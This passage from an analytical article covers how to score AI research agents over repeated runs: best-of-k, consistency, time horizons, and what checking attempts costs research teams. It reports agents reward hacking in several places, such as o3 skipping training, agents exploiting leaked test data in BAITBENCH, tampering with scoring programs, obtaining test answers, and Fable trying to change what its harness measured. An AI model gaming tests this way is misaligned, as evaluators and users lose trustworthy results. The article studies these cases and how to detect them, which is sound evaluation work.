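of the true accuracy. For 5,000 examples, this is 2.4 percentage points with eight models and 2.8 points with 64. Large validation sets thus keep the winner's curse small even when there are many attempts.

The formula doesn't cover an agent that uses each score to decide what to try next, because such an agent could have produced many more models than it did. Bertran and colleagues restored a guarantee by telling the agent only whether each model beat the previous best. With at most 50 models and seven improvements, their basic bound for 5,000 examples grows from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 for the seventh improvement. On hidden data, agents with this minimal feedback matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores.

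### When cheating sets the headline

Measurement noise lowers scores as often as it raises them, but reward hacking is an attempt to raise them. One cheating run among 64 contributes only a 64th of its inflated score to the average, but it can determine the best-of-64 score. If each run cheats with probability h, and a cheating run always gets the top score, cheating sets the best-of-k score with probability 1 − (1 − h)^k. When 5% of runs cheat, that probability is 34% for best-of-8, 56% for best-of-16 and 96% for best-of-64.

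One RE-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) while keeping the resulting model close to a reference version. METR found that OpenAI's o3 nearly always cheated, getting a fast time by skipping the training. In an independent repeat with ten runs, a language model judge marked all ten as cheating. Clearer instructions made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to three, but ten runs are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

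METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness.

Taking the best score does more damage when agents cheat in only some of their runs. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains three machine learning tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but does not help on hidden data. In one task, the same customers or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up their past results instead of predicting new ones. Seven agents attempted the tasks 180 times each, and two language models judged the runs.

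On average, the judges classified 57% of the runs as reward hacking, with rates from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most agents took the shortcut in some runs but not in others, on tasks with the same structure. On the task scored by accuracy, a typical hacked run's public score was 25 percentage points higher than its hidden score, compared with half a point for other runs. Someone who ran the same agent several times and kept the run with the best public score would therefore tend to discard the honest runs.

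Half of the runs included an explicit rule against such shortcuts, but the rule lowered the average rate only from 60% to 54%. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it did not help either.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as cheating, since the basic instructions asked for a high public score and did not mention validity. But six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method in most of their hacked runs. The effect on a best-of-k score is the same whether or not the agent acted knowingly.

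The tasks in *BAITBENCH* are designed to tempt agents, so 57% is not an estimate for research tasks in general. In *OWE-Bench*, where the final cases are hidden, Cole and colleagues found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. Only eight of those runs earned any points, and setting their scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points. Even at a rate of 1.3%, about 10% of sets of eight runs would include at least one attempt to cheat, if the attempts were spread evenly.

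### Screening out invalid runs

The most reliable protection is to make cheating ineffective. In *OWE-Bench*, tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the final check uses its own clean copy of the code. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested machine learning agents that could edit the program that scored them. The agents tampered with it in about half of the episodes, according to Prasad and colleagues, and locking the program stopped this.

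Hidden data protects against shortcuts that exist only in the public data, but agents may still find the hidden answers elsewhere, so the best scores need checking even when the scoring is secure. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran *AIRA2* on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they read the code behind those 11 successes, they found problems in five. In the worst case, an agent had obtained the test answers from a public source and scored a perfect 1.0, where the best published score was 0.78. Other solutions had trained on test data or used models that had probably seen the benchmark before.

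Evaluators find cheating by looking for implausibly high scores, having language models judge the logs, and reading runs themselves. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared detection methods on programming tasks and found that a language model judge was very effective in clear cases and that additional hidden tests helped only slightly. Unclear cases are harder to judge. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* agreed on 94% of runs overall, but on a task with nothing to learn except noise, one found reward hacking in 12% of runs and the other in 21%.

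A check for cheating that is accurate enough for average scores may not be accurate enough for best-of-k scores. If 10% of runs involve cheating and a judge catches nine out of ten of them, 1% of all runs contain undetected cheating. These runs hardly affect the average, but a set of 64 runs has a 47% chance of including at least one.

The evaluator must also decide what to do with the runs it catches. Suppose the 1.1 in the invented image task came from cheating:

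| Treatment of the 1.1 run | Single-run score | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as valid | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Set to zero | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Discarded | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Scoring a cheating run as zero treats it as a failed attempt, which is appropriate for a user who would have to throw the result away. Discarding the run estimates what the agent achieves when it doesn't cheat, but can leave too little data on tasks where cheating is common. R&D World reports that METR lost the data for several long tasks when it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs instead of counting them as failures. The estimated time horizon rose from 11.3 hours to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

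A person can check a reported maximum by reading the run logs from the highest score down and stopping at the first valid run. If the agent cheated in 5% of 64 runs and all of those runs scored above the others, the reader would reach a valid run after about four logs.

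## Measuring what a typical run delivers

Measures of ordinary performance use every run instead of only the best one. They include the mean, the median, the share of valid runs and the share of runs that beat the baseline. In the invented image task, the five runs scored 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1. One of the zeros came from a run that crashed, and the other from a run that produced code no better than the original. The share of valid runs, four out of five, distinguishes the two because it excludes only the crashed run.

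Invalid runs should count as zeros in the mean. Leaving out the crashed run would raise the mean from 0.38 to 0.475. An agent would also score better by crashing on a hard problem than by finishing it badly.

A user who depends on every run needs a stricter measure. One option is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. Another is to set a required success rate, such as 80%, and find how difficult tasks can get before the agent falls below it.

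### Fifteen attempts at five research problems

In *ResearchGym*, which removes the new method from five 2025 papers and asks agents to beat the older ones, typical and best results differ greatly. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran their main agent, with GPT-5 as its model, three times on each task. Each run had 12 hours and $10 of model use. The table gives one measure per task, and higher is better on all of them:

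| Task | Mean of 3 runs | Best of 3 | Best supplied method | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning (accuracy, %) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Materials science text (F1, %) | 14.0 | 41.9 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Matching images to text (recall, %) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining time series (CPD) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Reinforcement learning (return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

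In continual learning, a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The best of the three runs reached 80.4%, less than the 86.8% the agent could have reached by using a method in its starting folder unchanged. The mean of the three runs was 30.8%, so the other two averaged about 6%.

Over all five tasks, the mean normalised score is 0.39 and the best-of-3 score is 0.76. This scale does not subtract the baseline, and the supplied methods already average about 0.95 on it, so a score of 0.76 does not mean that agents got three-quarters of the way to the published results.

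The share of runs that reached each result describes the runs more clearly than the average does. Twelve of the 15 runs produced a valid result on the main part of their task, but on average the agent completed only 26.5% of all the parts. One of the 15 runs beat the best supplied method. Assuming every run had the same chance of doing so, the 95% interval for that chance is 0.2% to 32%.

That one run, on explaining time series, also beat the published method overall, but on only one of the two versions of the task's measure. It scored 0.589 on that version, 27% above the published method, and 0.525 on the other, below even the supplied method's 0.573. Its normalised score of 1.07 is the average of its two ratios to the published results. The researchers credit a good initial idea, a task that rewarded small improvements, and careful tracking of results.

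Agents in *ResearchGym* could call the grader while they worked, so they could tell which attempt was best. A user with the same grader could keep the supplied method whenever a run failed to beat it. With this rule, the average normalised score would be about 0.955 after one run per task and 0.970 after three, compared with 0.948 for the supplied methods alone. The low mean and the large gain from repeating runs would both almost disappear. The mean of 0.39 is the right figure if an agent's work goes straight into use, but it is too low if someone first compares the work with the existing method.

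GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these averages do not estimate what current agents can do. The researchers also tested two newer agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a normalised score above the supplied method's on any task.

### What repeats add when every run has the same idea

More attempts help most when they try different approaches. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on continual learning, and every run combined small trainable additions to a fixed model with a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for earlier categories. Agents settled on one approach early, often one suggested by the supplied code, and then adjusted the details.

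Running such an agent again changes how well it carries out the idea but rarely produces a new one. As runs are added, the best-of-k score therefore levels off near the result that a well-executed version of the idea would get. If that result is below the baseline, the chance of beating the baseline stays close to zero however many runs the evaluator adds. Three very different scores, as in continual learning, can therefore suggest far more room for improvement than there is.

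A better idea would not have been enough either. In another test, the researchers gave the agent a short description of the published method's main idea. On continual learning it reached 78.5%, slightly less than its best run without the hint. On reinforcement learning the agent understood the idea, which was to train on artificially generated experience, but its generator never produced any. It scored 71, compared with 4,102 for the published method. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results, since the agent spent most of the extra time on retries.

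### Measuring consistency separately from success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks every time, which its average success rate doesn't show. For each task, they run the agent K times and calculate the share of successes, p. Then

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so this measure means little without the success rate.

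The number of runs also affects the result. When success on every task is a coin flip, the true consistency is 0, but with K runs the formula gives 1/K on average, which is 0.2 for five runs and 0.125 for eight. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

Two other measures compare how the agent worked across runs. Trajectory consistency compares how often the agent used each type of action, and in what order, for each pair of runs. Resource consistency is based on how much cost, time and similar quantities vary, measured for each quantity as the standard deviation divided by the mean. If that ratio averages 0.5, resource consistency is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

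Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. The tasks were 165 general assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer service cases from τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model knows more ways to approach a problem.

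The researchers also computed an overall reliability score from an agent's consistency, its robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. This score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose substantially. It improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

Neither benchmark involves machine learning research, and each agent used only one harness, so the size of the effect on research tasks is unknown. Variation in an agent's working method is less of a fault in research than in customer service. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out trajectory consistency for open-ended creative work, and an agent that tries different approaches gives best-of-k more to select from. Low outcome consistency is a more serious fault, because a user can't predict from one success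 whether the next run will succeed.

Several models' success rates changed noticeably when the same instructions were phrased differently. Repeated runs of one fixed prompt don't capture this effect, so they may understate the variation users face.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's 50% time horizon is a single-run figure. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its runs. Human working time serves here as a measure of task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

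According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent makes six independent runs at each task. METR marks each run as a success or failure and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines on longer tasks. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

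80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Its 80% horizon is 27 minutes, about an eleventh of the 50% horizon.

A 50% success rate at the horizon can average over tasks that an agent always solves, tasks it never solves, and tasks it solves only sometimes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs could therefore raise the share of these tasks solved at least once from about one half to two-thirds, but no further unless more attempts would solve some of the tasks it always failed.

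The 80% horizon is less trustworthy than its precise values suggest, because the same two parameters must fit both easy and hard tasks. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Another analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

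The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slight change in success rate can also greatly shift an 80% horizon that falls in this 2-to-30-minute range.

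METR had too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate depended heavily on a handful of tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on the RE-Bench tasks among them.

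By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The long-run trend, which METR put at one doubling every six to seven months, is better established than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human task times used to calculate METR's horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

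An agent with a 12-hour horizon would fail half of its runs on tasks of that length, so a team cannot assume it can hand those tasks over. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially when errors have serious consequences and results are hard to check.

### One run per task is also a lottery

Reporting a typical run requires more than one run per task. A single run has the same expected score as an average over many runs, but its score can fall anywhere in the distribution, so comparing two agents this way also picks up chance variation in both scores.

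Sahu and Pandey repeatedly retrained a computer-use agent and measured how much its results varied. They estimate that if other studies' results vary as much, an improvement of typical published size would have the wrong sign about a third of the time when it is based on single runs.

In their published results, the agent was trained in five separate runs to click the right form field, and it succeeded in 22%, 100%, 78%, 78% and 78% of cases, a mean of 71%. The five runs described earlier, for a harder kind of click, had results from 0% to 86%, with a mean of 53%. Pairing each of the first five results with each of the others gives 25 possible single-run comparisons, and in 10 of them the correction with the lower mean scores higher.

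Sahu and Pandey withdrew two of their earlier claims after repeating the experiments. One was that training could not correct the harder kind of click at all. Rescoring the same trained model made almost no difference, and the random seed for training accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variation came from the choice of training data and from differences between otherwise identical runs, so rescoring a finished run can't replace doing a new one. These are training experiments, so the one-third figure does not carry over directly to agents doing machine learning research.

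Similar doubts apply to the side experiments in *ResearchGym*, which report one result per task. The average normalised score was 0.53 with the hint about the published method and 0.39 without it. If hinted runs vary as much as ordinary ones, the standard error of this difference is about 0.19, so the hint may have had no effect. Codex averaged 0.62, which is not clearly better than 0.39 either.

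The risk of a wrong ranking depends on the true gap between the agents relative to the spread, the standard deviation between runs of the same agent. If scores are roughly normal and both agents have the same spread, the figures are:

| True gap divided by spread | Wrong ranking with one run each | Runs per agent for a 5% risk of a wrong ranking | Runs per agent for an 80% chance of a significant result |
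|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 87 | 252 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 22 | 63 |
| 1 | 24% | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 8% | 2 | 4 |

"Significant" here means significant at the usual 5% level. The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low because an evaluator also has to estimate the spread. Sahu and Pandey's one-third risk corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 spreads, and reducing that risk to 5% would take 15 runs of each agent.

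Runs can be spread over a benchmark's tasks, as long as the conclusion is only about those tasks. *OWE-Bench* put GPT-6 Astra 2.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 over 26 tasks with eight runs each. If the standard deviation within a task is about 10 points for both models, as it seems to be for Claude Fable 5.2, the standard error of the gap is 1 point and the ranking is fairly safe. With one run per task, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the weaker model would come out ahead about 17% of the time.

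### How many runs support which claim

While a single verified success proves that an agent can do a task, showing that it can't, or that it can do so dependably, takes many more runs:

| Claim about one task, at 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeds less than 5% of the time | 59, all failures |
| The agent succeeds more than 80% of the time | 14, all successes |
| The agent succeeds more than 90% of the time | 29, all successes |
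| The agent succeeds more than 99% of the time | 299, all successes |
| The median score lies between the lowest and highest seen | 6 |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 4.4% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row, so 14 straight successes make a success rate of 80% or less implausible. If one run fails, it takes 22 runs in total, rather than 14, to support the claim that the rate is above 80%.

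The median of the score distribution lies outside the observed range only if all runs fall on the same side of it. For n runs, the probability of this is 2 × (1/2)^n, whatever the distribution's shape. With the three runs per task in *ResearchGym*, the probability is one quarter.

The number of runs needed to estimate a mean score depends on how much scores vary between runs and how precise the estimate must be. If normalised scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, an evaluator needs about 35 runs for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.1. Three runs give an interval of plus or minus 0.34, or wider once uncertainty about the standard deviation is included.

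Claims about a class of tasks require many different tasks, because repeating one task doesn't show which others the agent would fail. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, close to the 299 runs in the table. Fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If 2% were, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

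## What repeated attempts are worth to a research team

A research team can benefit from an agent that fails most of its runs, as long as the team can reject the failures quickly. Whether the team benefits depends on the agent's success rate, the time someone needs to check an attempt, and the time the work would take without the agent.

### An hour to check, eight hours to do by hand

Suppose an expert needs eight hours to do a task and one hour to check an agent's attempt at it. The expert checks attempts until one is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this takes 1/p checks on average, or 1/p hours. The agent saves time only if 1/p is less than eight, so p has to be above 0.125.

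With an agent at p = 0.2, an expert spends an average of five hours checking attempts per success, three hours less than the eight needed to do the task by hand. At p = 0.1, checking takes ten hours, two more than doing the task by hand. The agents' pass@8 scores, 83% and 57%, don't show that using the second agent takes longer than working by hand.

An expert would normally give up at some point and do the work by hand. Let c be the hours per check, H the hours by hand, and k the most attempts the expert will check. Each check has probability p of finding a success, so the expected number of checks is pass@k divided by p, and

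expected hours saved = pass@k × (H − c/p)

Allowing more attempts raises pass@k, which makes the saving or loss larger. It can't turn a loss into a saving, because whether the team saves or loses depends only on p, c and H.

| Success rate p | Checking hours per success | Pass@8 | Hours saved per task, with at most eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 34% | −4.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 57% | −1.1 |
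| 0.125 | 8 | 66% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 83% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.6% | 6.0 |

A team can thus lose time on an agent that solves almost two-thirds of its tasks within eight attempts.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every task. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 0.2, but an expert who checks up to eight attempts per task now loses 1.3 hours on average instead of saving 2.5, because each impossible task takes eight checks. Every failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible. After two failures, the chance that the next attempt is right has fallen from 20% to 11%, which is below the break-even point. The expert should therefore stop after two checks, which saves about 0.8 hours per task. A team can work out such a stopping point if it knows how pass@k grows on its own kind of task, but not from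 the single-run average alone.

The calculation also treats a failed attempt as worthless, which is often too harsh. Suppose that 10% of attempts are right and another 40% are near misses that the expert can repair in two hours. Finding a usable attempt takes two checks on average, and repairs add an average of 1.6 hours, for a total of 3.6 hours instead of eight. An agent with a low success rate against a demanding standard may therefore still be useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, even though two lead its index of AI capabilities. Whether they saved anyone time depends on how much repair their work needed.

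### When a program does the checking

If a program can check the attempts, they take almost no expert time, and the main cost is the runs themselves. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and needs eight hours to do the task, for a total of $800, while a day-long run costs $50 in GPU time and tokens. With automatic checking, the agent saves money if its single-run success rate p is above 50/800, or about 6%. If an expert spends an hour checking each attempt, the threshold rises to 150/800, or about 19%.

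When runs are short, an agent can be useful at a much lower success rate. If a half-hour run costs $1, an agent that succeeds once in a hundred runs produces a success for $100 on average. Its pass@64 of 47% reflects that value better than its single-run score of 1%, which makes it look useless. The time needed to check results also matters. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi and colleagues) reports one success in 15 runs. If a person spent an hour checking each run, that rate would mean 15 hours of reading per success, but the benchmark's own grading scripts find the success with almost no human time.

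Writing a checking program also takes time. If it takes four hours and p is 0.1, the team still saves time, because manual checks would take ten hours and doing the task itself would take eight. The team can also reuse the program for similar tasks. Even an imperfect program can help by reducing how much the expert has to read. The test in the earlier example passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, so 53% of the attempts it accepts from an agent with p = 0.1 are right. An expert who reads only the accepted attempts needs 1.9 hours per success instead of ten.

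### Which research work is cheap to check

Machine learning research includes work at both extremes of checking cost:

| Work | What shows that an attempt is good | Cost of finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on a GPU) | Its running time, and outputs that match the original's | Minutes of computer time |
| Lowering a model's training loss | The loss after a training run | Hours or days of GPU time |
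| Repairing a script in an ongoing project | The script runs and respects the project's earlier decisions | Minutes for the first, expert reading for the second |
| Interpreting a result | Other explanations fail | Expert time, often with new experiments |
| Designing an evaluation | It measures what its designers intended | Expert time, and experience of using it |
| Choosing a research direction | The work that follows succeeds | Expert opinion now, or months of research |

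Tasks near the top of the table suit repeated attempts, and agents have already improved on strong human results there. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Anthropic's Fable improved on the record solution by 22.0%, as measured by the test harness, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. All three models also tried to change what the harness measured, and Fable was the most persistent. A person therefore still has to read the winning code, but only once for the whole batch.

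An attempt can take a lot of compute even when its result is checked automatically. The company Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times on a contest about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Each run used eight GPUs for up to eight days, or up to 1,536 GPU-hours. The company also doubts that methods developed in such a contest would carry over to the training of real models. Someone would have to test that separately at larger scale, and the contest's score doesn't reduce the compute needed for that test.

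Script repair, in the middle of the table, shows how a simple check can mislead. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 requests from researchers' own projects, along with the project files exactly as they stood, including outdated versions and failed attempts. In one task, two attempts to repair a training script got training to run again, but one of them changed how the method handled coordinates, labels and losses, contrary to the paper the project followed. A program that only checked whether training resumed would have accepted both.

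The same thing happened across the benchmark. Three of the seven models each met about 69% of requests in full when graders checked only the requested output and general good practice. When graders also checked the project's earlier decisions and materials, the figures fell to between 28% and 40%. So only about 41% to 58% of the attempts that passed the simpler check were fully acceptable. A reviewer who knows the project has to find the flawed ones, and such reviewers are the people whose time is most valuable to the team.

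### When one success is enough

A research team needs to find a kernel, a training method or a proof only once, and it can discard the failed runs. If a team uses a training script 200 times a year at $500 a time, a version that runs 10% faster saves $10,000 a year. If each $50 agent run has a 2% chance of finding such a version, the expected cost of finding one is $2,500. The savings cover that cost within three months, even though most runs find nothing. Only the best result matters to this team, so best-of-k is the right score for it, with k set by its budget.

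Parallel runs strengthen the argument because they add no calendar time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an extreme example from mathematics, in which about ten thousand agents running an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. The agents worked as a group, so this was not strictly a best-of-10,000, but the economics are the same because the value lies in one result that a machine can confirm.

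### When reviewers are the limit

In Gusev and Bernal Neira's own experiment, by contrast, more runs would only have added to the work waiting for review. They gave groups of agents a short description of a research area, mostly in optimisation and physical science, and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review in full. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so the output had value.

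For a team in that position, useful output is proportional to the single-run success rate and hardly depends on k, the number of runs. With 40 hours of reviewing time a week and an hour per check, the team can check 40 attempts, which gives it eight good results from an agent with p = 0.2 and four from one with p = 0.1. Doing the tasks by hand would produce five in the same 40 hours.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among respondents who save time by using AI, 46% already lose over a quarter of that time to checking its work.

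The single-run figure is also more relevant when a project is a long chain of dependent steps. If an agent gets each of ten consecutive steps right 80% of the time, it completes the whole chain without a mistake in 11% of attempts. The best model in *ARE-bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average single-run score of 66.2% of requests fully met over three rounds. If failures were independent and nobody corrected them along the way, it would fully meet five such requests in a row only 13% of the time.

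Repeated attempts can keep a chain of steps from failing if each step is followed by a reliable check that takes few resources. With two attempts per step, each step in a ten-step chain succeeds 96% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 66% of the time. Research rarely allows such checks at every step. Lin and colleagues found that design, where checks take many resources, and the execution of experiments were among the three hardest stages for all seven models.

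### People and agents on a fixed task

The most direct way to learn what an agent is worth to researchers is to measure how much faster they work with it, an effect called uplift. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why this has become difficult. A METR experiment with data from early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. When METR repeated it with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The new experiment therefore probably missed the developers whom AI helped most and underestimated the speed-up. Records of working time also became unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

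METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids much of this. All participants used AI to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a language model, and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time, not counting time spent waiting for agents. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

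This result is closest to a single-run figure, where a person and a model together make one run. Within a session, though, the work resembles best-of-k, because the script's running time is easy to measure and a participant can have agents try many changes and keep the fastest version. The pilot therefore measured uplift where repeated attempts help most, and the 1.8 figure should not be applied to research in general.

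It also compares two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working alone. Speeding up one task speeds up the whole project by less. If work of this kind takes up 30% of a project's time and everything else stays the same, a 1.8-fold speed-up makes the project about 1.15 times as fast, and an infinitely fast agent would make it about 1.43 times as fast.

The pilot does show that a success rate can miss differences that matter to users. Opus 4.6 already passed the human-average threshold in 97% of its runs on RE-Bench, which also includes a task to speed up a fine-tuning script. Fable 5's success rate there could be at most three percentage points higher, yet people who used it worked almost twice as fast.

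Regular studies of this kind might be affordable. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that 50 tasks, each taking a software engineer with AI about an hour, would cost around $10,000 per new model. Using AI research experts could cost ten times as much. Having two or three people do each task would give a better estimate.

### Judgement with and without feedback

Experiments give quick feedback on some kinds of judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them when the research problem is fixed. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. A model counts as twice as good as an expert if it reaches the expert's score using half as much computing time for experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as an expert by this measure (95%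 interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the figure for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The human baseline resembles a best-of-k score, because Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best expert attempt on each. In RE-Bench, by contrast, the agents had more attempts than the experts. With three experts per task, the best is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above a typical one. If a standard deviation corresponded to a factor of two in efficiency, Opus 5.5 would be about four times as efficient as a typical expert. The figure of 2.3 is therefore cautious for a team that doesn't employ the best person for every problem.

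Choosing a research problem is harder to test because the outcome may take months to appear. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers instead of outcomes. A model was given two research proposals and had to pick the one the researchers preferred. Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the paper estimates human agreement at 77%.

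These percentages indicate how much such a judge could contribute as a selector. In the normal model of noisy selection, a judge whose scores have correlation ρ with true quality prefers the better of two candidates with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Agreement of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and 77% to a correlation of 0.75. In that model, the correlation is also the share of the gain from perfect selection that is recovered, so Fable 5 would recover about a third and a human researcher about three-quarters. Both figures are probably too high for everyday choices, because Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. The labels are also opinions, and nobody has yet seen which proposals would have succeeded. An agent that proposes 64 directions therefore gives a team much less than the value of the best one.

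*rTaste* (2026) tests an intermediate case. Agents read a recent paper, propose five inexpensive experiments, and predict whether each will reach a threshold set in advance. The experiments are then run to check the predictions. The agents were weaker at judging their own proposals, and wrong predictions waste a limited budget even when every experiment runs correctly. Companies seem to act accordingly, since a METR assessment cited in *rTaste* found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

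METR's November 2026 update also tested judgement. Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks relevant to AI research to the tasks they use to measure time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

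When every attempt fails, the single-run score and the best-of-k score are both zero, so the result on evaluation design does not favour either figure. It does suggest that extra attempts would only have given the team more to read. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of designs, since it takes 23 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below the break-even point of 12.5%. The philosophy task instead measures how well a model can act as a selector, and a weak result there means that a team can't hand the reading over to another model.

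Newsroom America's summary also suggests that the pattern arises from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method works best where a program can verify success, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. If that is right, agents succeed least often on work that is hard to check, and both the low success rate and the difficulty of checking reduce the value of repeated attempts.

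### A complete research project

Most of these tests cover one part of research, but Epoch AI's InnovationEval covers a whole project, from idea to write-up. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

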